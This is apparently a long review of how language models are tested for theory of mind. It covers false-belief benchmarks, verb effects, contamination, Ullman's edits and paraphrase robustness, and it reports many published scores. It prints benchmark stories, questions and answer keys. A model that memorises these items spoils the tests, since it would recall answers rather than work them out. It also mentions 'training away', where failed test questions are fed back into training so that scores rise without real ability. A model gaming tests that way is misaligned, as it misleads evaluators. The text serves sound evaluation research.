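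They also asked the model about plain facts, in 768 further passages. It was usually right about where the object was at the beginning and at the end, and about who had moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its original location, it tended to name Marta instead of David, and rewording the question did not help. This is odd because the model did better on David's beliefs, and David believes the wine is in the garage because he put it there.

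Rivière and colleagues also followed the models through training. Late in the pretraining of OLMo 2 13B, its accuracy on action probes suddenly rose for characters who had missed the move. At the same time, its accuracy on "thinks" probes fell for characters who had seen it. A general shift towards answering Start would produce both changes, so the rise does not by itself show that the model got better at tracking beliefs. Instruction training later improved the answers to action probes in false-belief stories but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

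### Whether the verb effect rules out belief tracking

The 613 people chose Start more often after "thinks", but nobody concludes from this that they cannot follow what David believes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise argue that the crossover does not imply that a model lacks genuine theory of mind, because associations with the verb could help or hinder such reasoning without replacing it.

The hint is also a legitimate part of the language. A reader who is good at working out what narrators intend may be more sensitive to the difference between "thinks" and "knows". This might be why the effect grows with model size, although a larger model could equally have learned a cruder association more strongly. The studies so far can't distinguish these explanations.

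It is more informative to hold the wording fixed and measure how much the answer depends on the character's knowledge. OLMo 2 32B chose Start in 98% of the "thinks" passages when the character had missed the move and in 65% when he had seen it. With an action probe, the figures were 83% and 25%. Its answers therefore depended on what the character saw under both wordings, and a rule based on the verb alone cannot produce that result. For the 1B model, the same differences were only 4 and 2 points, so its answers barely depended on what the character saw under either wording.

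Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose a stricter standard, crediting a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well whether the character's belief is true or false. This seems too strict, since they also note that adults find the true-belief passages somewhat harder than the false-belief ones. But OLMo 2 13B, whose answers depend twice as much on the verb as on the events, should not get credit for its 94% score on the passages that suit it.

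### Asking for a belief, an action or a judgement

Some tests include a question about what a character will do, to check whether a model can apply what it has worked out about the character's mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions for each story, about what the character is aware of, what she will do, and whether her action was reasonable.

In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. Three questions follow: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould, will she pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, was this reasonable? Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

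The stories in SimpleToM avoid words such as "sees", "notices" and "believes". To answer one question, for example, a reader has to know that cans are opaque and that shoppers don't open them. In BigToM, by contrast, a sentence may state that a character does not notice a change, and a model could learn to respond to that phrase. Language models wrote 3,600 stories for SimpleToM across ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales and locked phones. Three people checked each story, and SimpleToM includes only the 1,147 that all three approved in every respect.

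They tested 21 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. These are some of the scores, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
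| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All six models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware of the problem, but often predicted that she would act as if she knew about it. GPT-4o's written reasoning shows how this can happen. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because the toolbox contained a snake, which only the reader knew.

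Gu and colleagues asked human participants the three questions about 50 of the stories. The participants' accuracy fell much less than the models' from the awareness question to the other two. The comparison somewhat favours people, because human reviewers had already removed every story whose answers they disputed.

### What the SimpleToM gap measures

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what a character knows but fail to apply it. Their stories make this hard to establish because the character is unaware of the problem in every story. The correct action is therefore always the one that ignores the problem, and the correct judgment is always that this action is reasonable. A model that always answered "not aware", always chose the action that deals with the problem, and always judged ignoring it unreasonable would score 100% on awareness, 0% on action and 0% on judgment.

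The researchers left out true-belief stories because one of these alone cannot show whether a model considered the character's beliefs. Pairing a false-belief story with a matching true-belief version would show whether the model's prediction changes with what the character knows. In the true-belief version of Mary's story, she would open the can at the shelf and find the mould before walking to the cashier. A model that always predicted "report the mould" would be right about this version, and its failure in the original story would look more like a fixed preference than an inability to apply a belief.

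In the 192 passages, as in SimpleToM, many models did worse on action probes than on belief probes when the character was uninformed. When the character was informed, these models did better on the action probes. This gives some reason to expect that the gap in SimpleToM would also reverse if the character were informed.

Scores far below 50% also suggest a systematic preference. Llama 3.1 405B called the character's action reasonable only 10% of the time. "Reasonable" can mean justified by what Mary knew or sensible given the mould, and anyone who took it the second way would always answer "no". Gu and colleagues tried several rewordings on three models, and none scored above 30%, so the exact phrasing doesn't fully explain the low scores. The models may still have been judging the action by its outcome rather than by what the character knew.

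Reminders narrowed the gap. When the prompt included the awareness question and the model's own answer to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 58.2% to 89.5% on actions but only from 10.0% to 25.8% on judgements. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less, and slightly lowered Llama's score on actions. Telling the models to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of raised accuracy on actions to between 87% and 93% for all three models tested.

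These models could therefore use the character's ignorance when reminded of it. They often failed to use it without a reminder, which would be the more important finding for an assistant that has to notice for itself that a user is unaware of a danger. But the reminders also point towards the correct answer, because every character in the set is unaware. Adding informed characters would show whether the reminders improve reasoning or merely shift the models' preference from one answer to another.

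GPT-5's results elsewhere suggest that action questions are not hard for it in general. In Yongsatianchot's violin story, GPT-5 was almost certain, at all three reasoning-length settings, that the girl would look first in the container where she had left her violin. That story states that she was away during the move, and neither container is the more responsible place to look. In SimpleToM, the reader has to infer the character's ignorance, and the wrong action is often the one that protects somebody from harm. GPT-5 nearly always made the inference when asked directly, so its errors seem more likely to come from the appeal of the safer action, though nobody has tested this by varying the two factors separately.

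Results from October 2026 are further evidence that the gap is not a fixed property of models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compared three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, their accuracy was 21 to 72 points higher on awareness than on the other two questions combined. On OpenToM the difference was never more than 9 points, and on DynToM, which follows changes in characters' mental states over five scenes, one model showed the reverse. But the tests divide their questions differently, and OpenToM's "applied" questions, for instance, are themselves about beliefs.

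### Varying and reporting the probe

A false-belief test should include at least two probes, one that names a belief and one that names an action, and use each with both false-belief stories and true-belief controls. Evaluators should report all four scores, or the Start rate in each cell, because averaging over the probes hides the crossover and averaging over the stories hides a preference for one place.

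Two probes are not enough to show which word matters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list using only two verbs as a limitation and suggest adding others, such as "believe" and "assume". The action probes also need variety, including some that do not imply success. For example, "David looks first in the" is safer than "David goes to get the wine from the", which can imply that he finds the wine there.

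"Knows" is unsuitable for a false-belief story. If the wine is in the fridge and David believes it is in the garage, neither place correctly completes "David knows the wine is in the". However, "knows" is the natural verb for true-belief controls. If a model answers those controls correctly after "knows" but not after "thinks", the verb is probably causing its errors.

Translators have to make the same choice. Mandarin has a neutral verb for "think", *rènwéi*, and another, *yǐwéi*, which speakers typically use when the belief may well be wrong. A translated test that used *yǐwéi* throughout would give away the answer to every false-belief question and make the true-belief controls misleading.

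Asking about a second character, Marta, adds a check without requiring new stories. The correct answer to the question about her never changes, so any change in the model's answers must come from something irrelevant to what she knows.

Questions about beliefs, actions and judgements should be scored separately, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* recommends, because an intervention can improve one score and lower another. Giving Llama 3.1 8B a solved example raised its accuracy on actions from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

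The report should also state the exact prompt and the scoring method. Across 21 instruction-trained models, Trott and colleagues found an average accuracy of 59.4% when the model completed the passage and 62% when the same passage ended in a question. Differences can be larger: Gu and colleagues report 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleToM's judgement questions, while the later study, which compared the probabilities of the answer options, reports 26.2% for the same model.

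## Familiar plots, and small edits that reverse the correct answer

A model can also get a false-belief question right because the story was in its training data. Textbooks, lecture notes and research papers have retold the story of Sally's marble for forty years, nearly always with the answer. A model trained on that text could repeat the answer without working out what Sally saw.

One way to check is to keep the plot but change a detail so that the familiar answer is wrong. If Sally's basket and Anne's box are both made of glass, Sally can see where the marble is as soon as she looks, and "basket" is no longer correct. Edits like this exposed serious failures in 2023 models. Newer models handle most of them, although the answer keys for some of the edited stories are doubtful.

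### Remembering an item, a copy or a plot

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The data may instead contain only an item's plot, which is harder to prevent.

| What the training data contains | What the model could do | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The test item, word for word | Recall the answer | Search the data for the exact text |
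| A close copy with other names and objects | Recall the answer and swap in the new words | Search for similar text, or write new stories |
| Only other stories with the same plot | Assume the usual ending, in which the character looks in the old place | Edit the plot so that the usual ending is wrong |

A model can legitimately use its knowledge of a familiar plot, because people do look for things where they left them. But it can go wrong if it applies this rule without checking that the character was away, could not see the new place and heard nothing about the move.

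### New items, withheld items and searches of training data

Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the objection that the tasks came from earlier publications and so were probably in GPT-4's training data.

The simplest safeguard is to write new items. For Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote all forty tasks. This prevents a model from recalling the exact item, but a new story can still closely follow an old pattern. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The sentences in the two stories match almost one for one. Each story states what the container holds, what it does not hold,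 and what the label says, and that someone who has never seen the container before reads the label.

Researchers can also keep their items private. Nickel and colleagues plan to release theirs only to people who request access. This slows leaks but doesn't stop them, because papers print examples and anyone who tests a closed model has to send it the questions. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model on the questions it got wrong. They compare this to a multiplication program that adds each failed problem to a table of answers, which raises its score without teaching it to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after the test. Keeping items private also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes.

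Outside researchers can search a model's training data only when the developer publishes it, as the makers of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 do. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked both models' data for the 192 passages. For pretraining, they set aside sources that seemed unlikely to contain the passages, such as Wikipedia, code and academic papers, and searched the index of the web crawl for known addresses of the dataset. They found seven hits, but the crawler had saved only the surrounding pages, not the passages. They ran a word-for-word search only on the later training data, about 437,000 samples for OLMo 2 and three million for OLMo 3, and found no matches.

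The OLMo models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the passages. A copy could still exist at an address the researchers did not know, or in a source they set aside. Their own paper includes one of the scenarios. A word-for-word search also misses paraphrases.

Searching the training data for particular test items cannot show that a model doesn't know the plot. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that the passages closely resemble the Sally-Anne story, and suggest training a model on text that contains no such stories. It would be hard to find every story to leave out, and the training would be expensive, costing much more than editing the plot.

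### Kosinski's claim and the transparent bag

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released the first version of his study under the title *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He reported that the best model he tested, GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children. Every story in this version was a false-belief scenario. He added the true-belief controls only later.

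Kosinski argued that his results meant either that language models now have theory of mind or that psychologists need to rethink standard tests they have used on children for decades. He accepted the tests as valid, so he concluded that the models have theory of mind.

Later that month, Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by testing GPT-3.5 on edited versions of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, added "so you can see what is inside", and removed the sentence saying that Sam cannot see in. Sam still has never seen the bag before and still reads the label.

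The model had to complete two sentences about Sam. One was "She believes that the bag is full of". The other said that she was delighted to have found the bag and stopped before naming what she loves eating, so a reader has to infer from her delight what she thinks is in the bag.

| | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| What Sam can see | the label | the label and the popcorn |
| What she should believe | chocolate | popcorn |
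| GPT-3.5 on what she believes | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| GPT-3.5 on what she loves eating | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

The edit had almost no effect on the model's answer to the direct question about Sam's belief, but it changed the answer about what she loves eating. A model that inferred one belief for Sam and used it for both questions would have given the same answer to both.

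The model's correct answer about Sam's favourite food also depended on a single space. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for that question too, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, the model favoured "chocolate" by 53% to 39%.

### Ullman's eight edits

Ullman made four edits to the popcorn story and four to an unexpected-transfer story. In the original transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John then comes home, not knowing what happened while he was away. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability, both as the place John thinks the cat is and as the place he will look for it.

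The last two columns below show the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the answer that was correct before the edit. For the popcorn story, the action question is about what Sam loves eating.

| Edit | Correct answer now | Old answer, belief question | Old answer, action question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | unknown | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her what is inside | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
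| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The failure about Mark is especially revealing because that edit adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model answered with near certainty that he thought it was in the basket. Rivière and colleagues later found a milder form of the same error when they asked OLMo 2 13B about Marta and the wine.

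Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261. It would be a mistake to say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that we must choose between Kosinski's two options. A false-belief test, like the mirror test, can be valid for children without being valid for a machine.

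Passing an edited story is informative only if the model also passes the original. A model that ignored beliefs and always reported the facts would fail the original stories but pass seven of the eight edits, all except the one in which Sam cannot read.

### From examples to error rates

Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could fail, but not how often such failures occur. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues built a set of 183 questions on 40 stories, 110 on unexpected contents and 73 on unexpected transfer. They started from Kosinski's false-belief stories and wrote up to four edited versions of each, following Ullman's list. For the unexpected-contents stories they also wrote true-belief versions, in which the label matches the contents. One researcher wrote each new story and another checked it.

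Accuracy fell on the edited stories. When the edit made a mislabelled container transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Choosing at random between the contents and the label would have scored 50%, so both models were biased toward the label.

### SCALPEL and the missing inference

A model that gives a wrong answer about a transparent container could have missed any of several inferences. To predict what Anna believes about a clear tub of ice cream labelled "jam", it has to infer that she can see into the tub, that she looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognises the ice cream.

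Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the steps separately. Their method, SCALPEL, makes a series of small changes to a story, each stating one inference outright. If accuracy rises, the model was probably failing to make that inference. They used 14 of the transparent-container scenarios from Shapira and colleagues' set and ran each version 20 times on 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They later ran the last two versions below, on GPT-4 only.

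| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
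| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised what was inside raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90%. The two later versions tested whether the length of the added sentence or its mention of her mind could explain that jump. One said in a sentence of the same length that she recognised the label, and the other said that she visualised the contents, but neither helped nearly as much.

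Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the plot. All the versions keep the familiar plot, so a model that relied on it alone would have kept answering "jam". Their conclusion seems right, but the 90% figure may overstate GPT-4's ability. In an earlier version of the paper, Pi and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that "recognises" may be too strong a hint. A story that says Anna recognises the contents nearly states what she believes. The comparison with "visualises" does not settle whether the hint is too strong, since a person can visualise jam after reading a label that says "jam".

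Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of these errors to a limited model of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A language model that has only read text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not know what one reveals. But the results by version suggest a different cause. The models improved when told that Anna had looked and recognised the contents, although telling them that anyone could see inside had not helped. They had failed to infer what she knew from what she could see, and this inference is central to a false-belief test. Pi and colleagues say that such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

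### Ten kinds of edit

Nickel and colleagues applied edits more systematically, using five kinds from Ullman and five new ones. Their set includes many controls, so the table covers only the questions that would involve a false belief in the unedited story. The table gives the average for six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. In the step-by-step condition, the model listed the character's belief after each sentence before answering.

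| Edit | Answering directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| The question is about another character | 72% | 77% |
| Unrelated details added | 67% | 79% |
| The object changes by itself, as fruit ripens | 56% | 44% |
| The character can go by what usually happens | 51% | 52% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
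| The character can infer the contents from someone's feelings | 38% | 26% |
| A known liar gives information | 36% | 61% |
| The character cannot understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| "On" replaces "in" | 33% | 24% |

Adding unrelated details barely changed accuracy when the models answered directly, so longer stories alone do not explain the failures. Accuracy fell most when the edit changed what the character could see, understand or infer. For example, when answering directly, Llama 3 70B got every question right on the unedited stories and on those with unrelated details, but only 43% when the container was transparent and 20% when "on" replaced "in".

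Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved accuracy on the unedited stories and on those with a known liar. It lowered accuracy for four kinds of edit: objects that change by themselves, conclusions from feelings, labels the character cannot understand, and "on" in place of "in". Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, loses influence as the model writes out the later steps. Writing out the steps of a familiar plot may also draw the model towards its usual ending. This would explain both the lower accuracy when the character cannot understand the label and the gain on stories with added details, where the usual ending is still correct.

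The general drop on edited stories is well supported, but the samples are too small to rank the edits exactly. Each of the seven base scenarios supplies two of these questions, so no model answered more than 14 for any kind of edit. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3 70B's 43% runs from 22% to 67%. For labels the character cannot understand, the fall from 35% to 27% is a difference of four answers out of 48 across all six models.

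Nickel and colleagues also set a standard for robust theory of mind, which requires a model to score above 50% on every kind of edit. None of the six models met it, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The standard is low, since guessing between two answers would average 50%.

### Reasoning models and the "classic" task

The models in those studies answered at once or reasoned only when prompted to. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which were trained to reason before answering. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Because Ullman's stories had been public since 2023, De Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of his edits.

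These models all got full marks on three classic first-order Sally-Anne stories. On three second-order ones, only Grok 3 mini lost marks, for mixing up what two characters knew.

Results on the edited stories depended heavily on the edit. The table totals the published scores, with one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half a point for a partly correct response. The two difficult edits are in the transfer stories, where either the containers are transparent or the object is on the containers.

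| Model | Two difficult edits (4 questions) | Five other edits (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1 | 8.5 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0 | 7 |

Some of the points lost on the other edits may be due to flawed questions. In one story, a friend tells Jake that a box labelled "nike shoes" holds toys, and Jake believes him. The true-or-false statement that follows is that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box. R1 first inferred that Jake would expect toys and so should not be delighted, but then treated his delight as part of the story and answered "true".

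Claude without reasoning made a clearer mistake. Jake puts toys in a box, writes a label, and reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model could solve the problem but did not do so reliably. The follow-up question may also have helped, since Claude began its second answer by telling the researchers they were right to question the first.

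They conclude that training models to reason makes their existing abilities more reliable but does not add a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's improvement from 7 points to 10 fits this conclusion, but it is a small difference on ten questions.

### Whether the two keys are sound

The two difficult stories have the same structure:

| | Transparent containers | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|
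| In the room | Adu, Lin, a flower, an aquarium, and a transparent plastic bag with water | Adu, Lin, a flower, a suitcase, and a chest |
| Before school | Adu puts the flower in the bag | Adu puts the flower on the chest |
| While Adu is at school | Lin moves the flower to the aquarium and leaves for a swimming class | Lin moves the flower onto the suitcase and leaves for a swimming class |
| Ending | Adu goes back in, and the story adds that he "doesn't know what happened" there during his absence | The same |
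| Questions | Where will Adu look for the flower? Where does he think it is? | The same |
| Expected answer | aquarium | suitcase |

Claude's reasoning summary for the suitcase story lists the events correctly, followed by the sentence "This is a classic false belief task" and the conclusion that Adu will look on the chest, where he left the flower. The summary doesn't mention whether he can see the flower from where he is standing.

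"Chest" is a defensible answer, although it looks like a model recognising a plot and missing the edit. The expected answer depends on Adu having looked around and noticed the flower, but the reader learns only that he enters the room and, in the next sentence, that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Strictly, he could see the flower on the suitcase without knowing how it got there. But a reader who assumes that the narrator included that sentence for a reason may take it to mean that Adu still knows nothing about the move.

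Asking where Adu "will look" makes the expected answer even harder to defend. People do not usually look for something already in view, so the question suggests that he has not found the flower yet. In that case, he would start with the chest or the bag.

Ullman's version of the "on" story included the sentence "John looks around the room", which de Haan and colleagues left out. Even with that sentence, GPT-3.5 gave the old answer a 97% probability for what John thought, which made the failure harder to excuse. Ullman also reports that the errors on the transparent version persisted when he added that John looked around carefully.

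De Haan and colleagues did not ask people to answer the two stories, so their study doesn't show how many readers would choose "suitcase" or "aquarium". When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, researchers should check the answer key as carefully as the models. A better version would drop the sentence about what Adu doesn't know, say that he looks around the room, and ask where he now thinks the flower is. An otherwise identical story with closed, opaque containers would show whether the model had simply learned that looking around means finding the object.

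### The visualisation explanation

De Haan and colleagues explain the failures differently. They argue that people picture the scene and immediately see that the flower is in plain view, while a language model has to derive this from the words in many small steps. They therefore doubt that the edits are as trivial as Ullman's title suggests.

Their own results count partly against this. Another edit used a shoe box made of see-through cardboard, with toys inside and "nike shoes" on the label. The four reasoning models scored 7.5 out of 8 on it, although a reader could picture that scene in the same way. The shoe-box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", and it has no closing sentence about what Jake doesn't know. Either difference could explain the better scores without mental images.

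Showing the model a picture would be a more direct test. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* did this with the story of the violin and the four containers. GPT-5 responded to the images much as it had to the text, but its answers to the text were already nearly perfect, so pictures could hardly have improved them. Adding a picture to the story about Adu would be more informative.

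### More reasoning, but the same average

The simplest edit that reverses the correct answer is to let the character see the object being moved. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Kim and colleagues' 2025 study on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi that includes both false-belief and true-belief questions.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
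| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score on false-belief questions rose 37 points to nearly perfect, but its score on true-belief questions fell so much that its average hardly changed. This is what one would expect if longer reasoning made it more likely to treat every story as a false-belief story. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown only the improvement.

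OpenAI's o1 is an exception to this pattern. It scored at least 96% on false-belief questions at every effort level, and its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% as effort increased. ToMi's answer key also has known gaps about what characters can see, and some may remain after the rewording. Even so, these results weaken the case that reasoning simply makes models more robust.

### What else an edit might test

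Hu and colleagues object more broadly that an edited story often demands more than the original. In the transparent-bag story, the reader has to know what transparency implies, combine this with the misleading label, and then update Sam's belief. A model that can represent beliefs might still fail because it cannot handle the physical detail or because it has more to keep track of. As models improve, researchers will need more complicated edits to make them fail, and the tests may increasingly measure general reasoning. Ullman is a co-author, so this objection partly qualifies his own earlier argument.

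Studies of people give the objection some support. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on edited stories, though they still did much better than the models. Developmental psychologists have had a similar debate about children, some of whom show signs of understanding other minds only when a task makes fewer other demands.

The objection applies much better to some edits than to others. Asking about Mark instead of John requires no physical reasoning and hardly lengthens the story. Unrelated details did not lower the accuracy of the models Nickel and colleagues tested when those models answered directly. GPT-4 still had trouble with transparent containers when Pi and colleagues told it that anyone could see inside. The objection is more convincing for the story about Adu and the suitcase, where the reader has to infer the room, the line of sight and the glance.

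Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands of each test, add controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. For the transparent bag, one control could ask what Sam can see through the plastic. A model that answers "popcorn" and then says she believes the bag is full of chocolate has worked out what she can see but failed to apply it to her belief. If it gets the first question wrong too, its answer about her belief is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

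The newest model in these studies is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores do not cover the leading systems of late 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, still describes frontier models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but failing when the format changes slightly.

How much the extra demands matter also depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can represent a false belief should keep everything else as easy as possible. A company that plans to use the model where a mistake could hurt someone needs it to get the transparent-bag scenario right, whichever step is difficult.

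## Telling the same events in different surface forms

The edits in the last section changed what a character could know, so the correct answer changed too. The opposite test keeps the events and the correct answer fixed and changes only how the story is told. A model that works out what the character knows should answer every version correctly, but one that has learned to respond to a phrase such as "exited the kitchen" may fail when the phrase disappears.

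### One event sequence in four versions

Ivan and Lucy are in a workshop, and there is a torch in the toolbox. Ivan leaves, and Lucy moves the torch to the locker. Where does Ivan think the torch is? He thinks it is in the toolbox. A writer has to check that the toolbox is still the correct answer after every rewrite.

| Version | Story | Is the answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare template | Ivan entered the workshop. Lucy entered the workshop. The torch is in the toolbox. The toolbox is in the workshop. Ivan exited the workshop. Lucy moved the torch to the locker. The locker is in the workshop. | Yes, if people in a room know what its containers hold. |
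| Paraphrase | Ivan and Lucy walked into the workshop, where the toolbox held a torch. Ivan stepped out. Lucy stowed the torch in the locker by the bench. | Yes. Ivan is outside before the move, and the locker is inside. |
| Dialogue | "I've put the torch back in the toolbox," said Ivan. "I'm off to buy lunch." He shut the door behind him. A little later Lucy turned to Sam. "I needed room for the drill," she said, "so I've moved the torch to the locker." | Yes. Ivan has gone before Lucy speaks. Sam is new, but he tells Ivan nothing. |
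| Unfamiliar setting | Ivan and Lucy are deep in a salt mine, looking at a fuse in a clay jar. Ivan climbs to the surface. Lucy moves the fuse to an iron chest. | Yes, with "clay jar" for "toolbox". Ivan cannot see or hear Lucy through the rock. |

The dialogue is easy to get wrong. Suppose Lucy speaks a moment earlier, before Ivan leaves. He says he is off to buy lunch, and she replies, "Fine, I'll put the torch in the locker while you're out." She still moves the torch from the toolbox to the locker while he is gone, but he has heard the plan and should now expect to find it in the locker. An answer key copied from the template would mark "the locker" wrong.

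The template contains no speech, so its writer didn't have to consider who could hear what. But a new genre or setting can give characters new ways to learn things. On a space station, for instance, the crew might all hear each other through headsets.

### New words for a fixed template

In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar and colleagues reworded each of ToMi's stock sentences. They generated alternatives with GPT-3 and removed the incorrect ones by hand, which left 19 ways to say that someone left a room and 18 ways to say that someone moved an object. The new set, ParaphrasedToMi, also varies the names, objects and rooms, but keeps ToMi's event structure.

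Models trained on the original sentences did much worse on the new ones. Textual Time Travel, a network designed for this kind of story, had averaged 92.3% on ToMi and lost 54 percentage points. A version of GPT-3 trained on 6,000 ToMi examples had averaged 98.5%. It lost 40 points on false-belief questions but did about as well as before on the other types. This would fit a model that had learned to associate the Start location with the exact words for leaving a room, although the study did not test that directly. Models without ToMi training also did worse on the reworded stories.

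A few of the paraphrases change the correct answer. The published substitutes for "entered" include "approached", which doesn't put the character in the room. This does little harm in a false-belief story, because the character later leaves the room and so must have been inside. In the true-belief control, he never leaves. If Ivan only "approached the workshop", the reader has no reason to think he saw Lucy move the torch, but the answer key still lists "locker".

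The substitutes for "exited" include "tiptoed from". If Ivan tiptoes out, he still thinks the torch is in the toolbox, but Lucy may not notice that he has gone. She would then assume he saw the move, which changes the second-order answer. Such wordings are a small minority, so they cannot explain a loss of 54 points, but a paraphrase can keep the answer to one question about a story while changing the answer to another.

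### New names, numbers and settings

Changing only the nouns is easier to do safely. *ToMChallenges* (2023) has 30 variations each of the Sally-Anne and Smarties tests, with different people, places and objects. This prevents a model from recalling the exact item, but the sentences keep their familiar pattern.

A designer can also replace nouns with neutral symbols, such as the letters that replaced object names in MMToM-QA. StorySim, the simulator in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, uses numbered rooms. Nobody expects a particular object to be in a numbered room, so the problem with ToMi's pantry can't arise. The stories are less natural, but 12 students still answered 96% of the questions correctly.

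StorySim can also place the same sequence of events in different settings. People enter and leave rooms off a hallway, jump in and out of holes in a field, or join and leave conference calls. GPT-4's accuracy was similar across the three settings under most conditions. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the stories, GPT-4's accuracy fell meaningfully in only one setting, and only when the unseen move came soon after the last move the character saw. GPT-4 therefore seems to have relied much less on exact wording than the models trained on ToMi.

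The plot made more difference. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on a five-event copy of the Sally-Anne story, but 75% and 87% on randomly generated stories of the same length. Familiarity may explain part of the gap. But the questions for the random stories are about where a person is, not where a toy is, and the events follow a different pattern, so these stories may be harder.

Translation changes nearly every word. *XToM* (2025) uses questions in several languages, including a set based on ToMi, to test whether models reason about mental states consistently across them. The comparison is fair only if the translators choose neutral verbs for "think".

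### Conversations in place of narration

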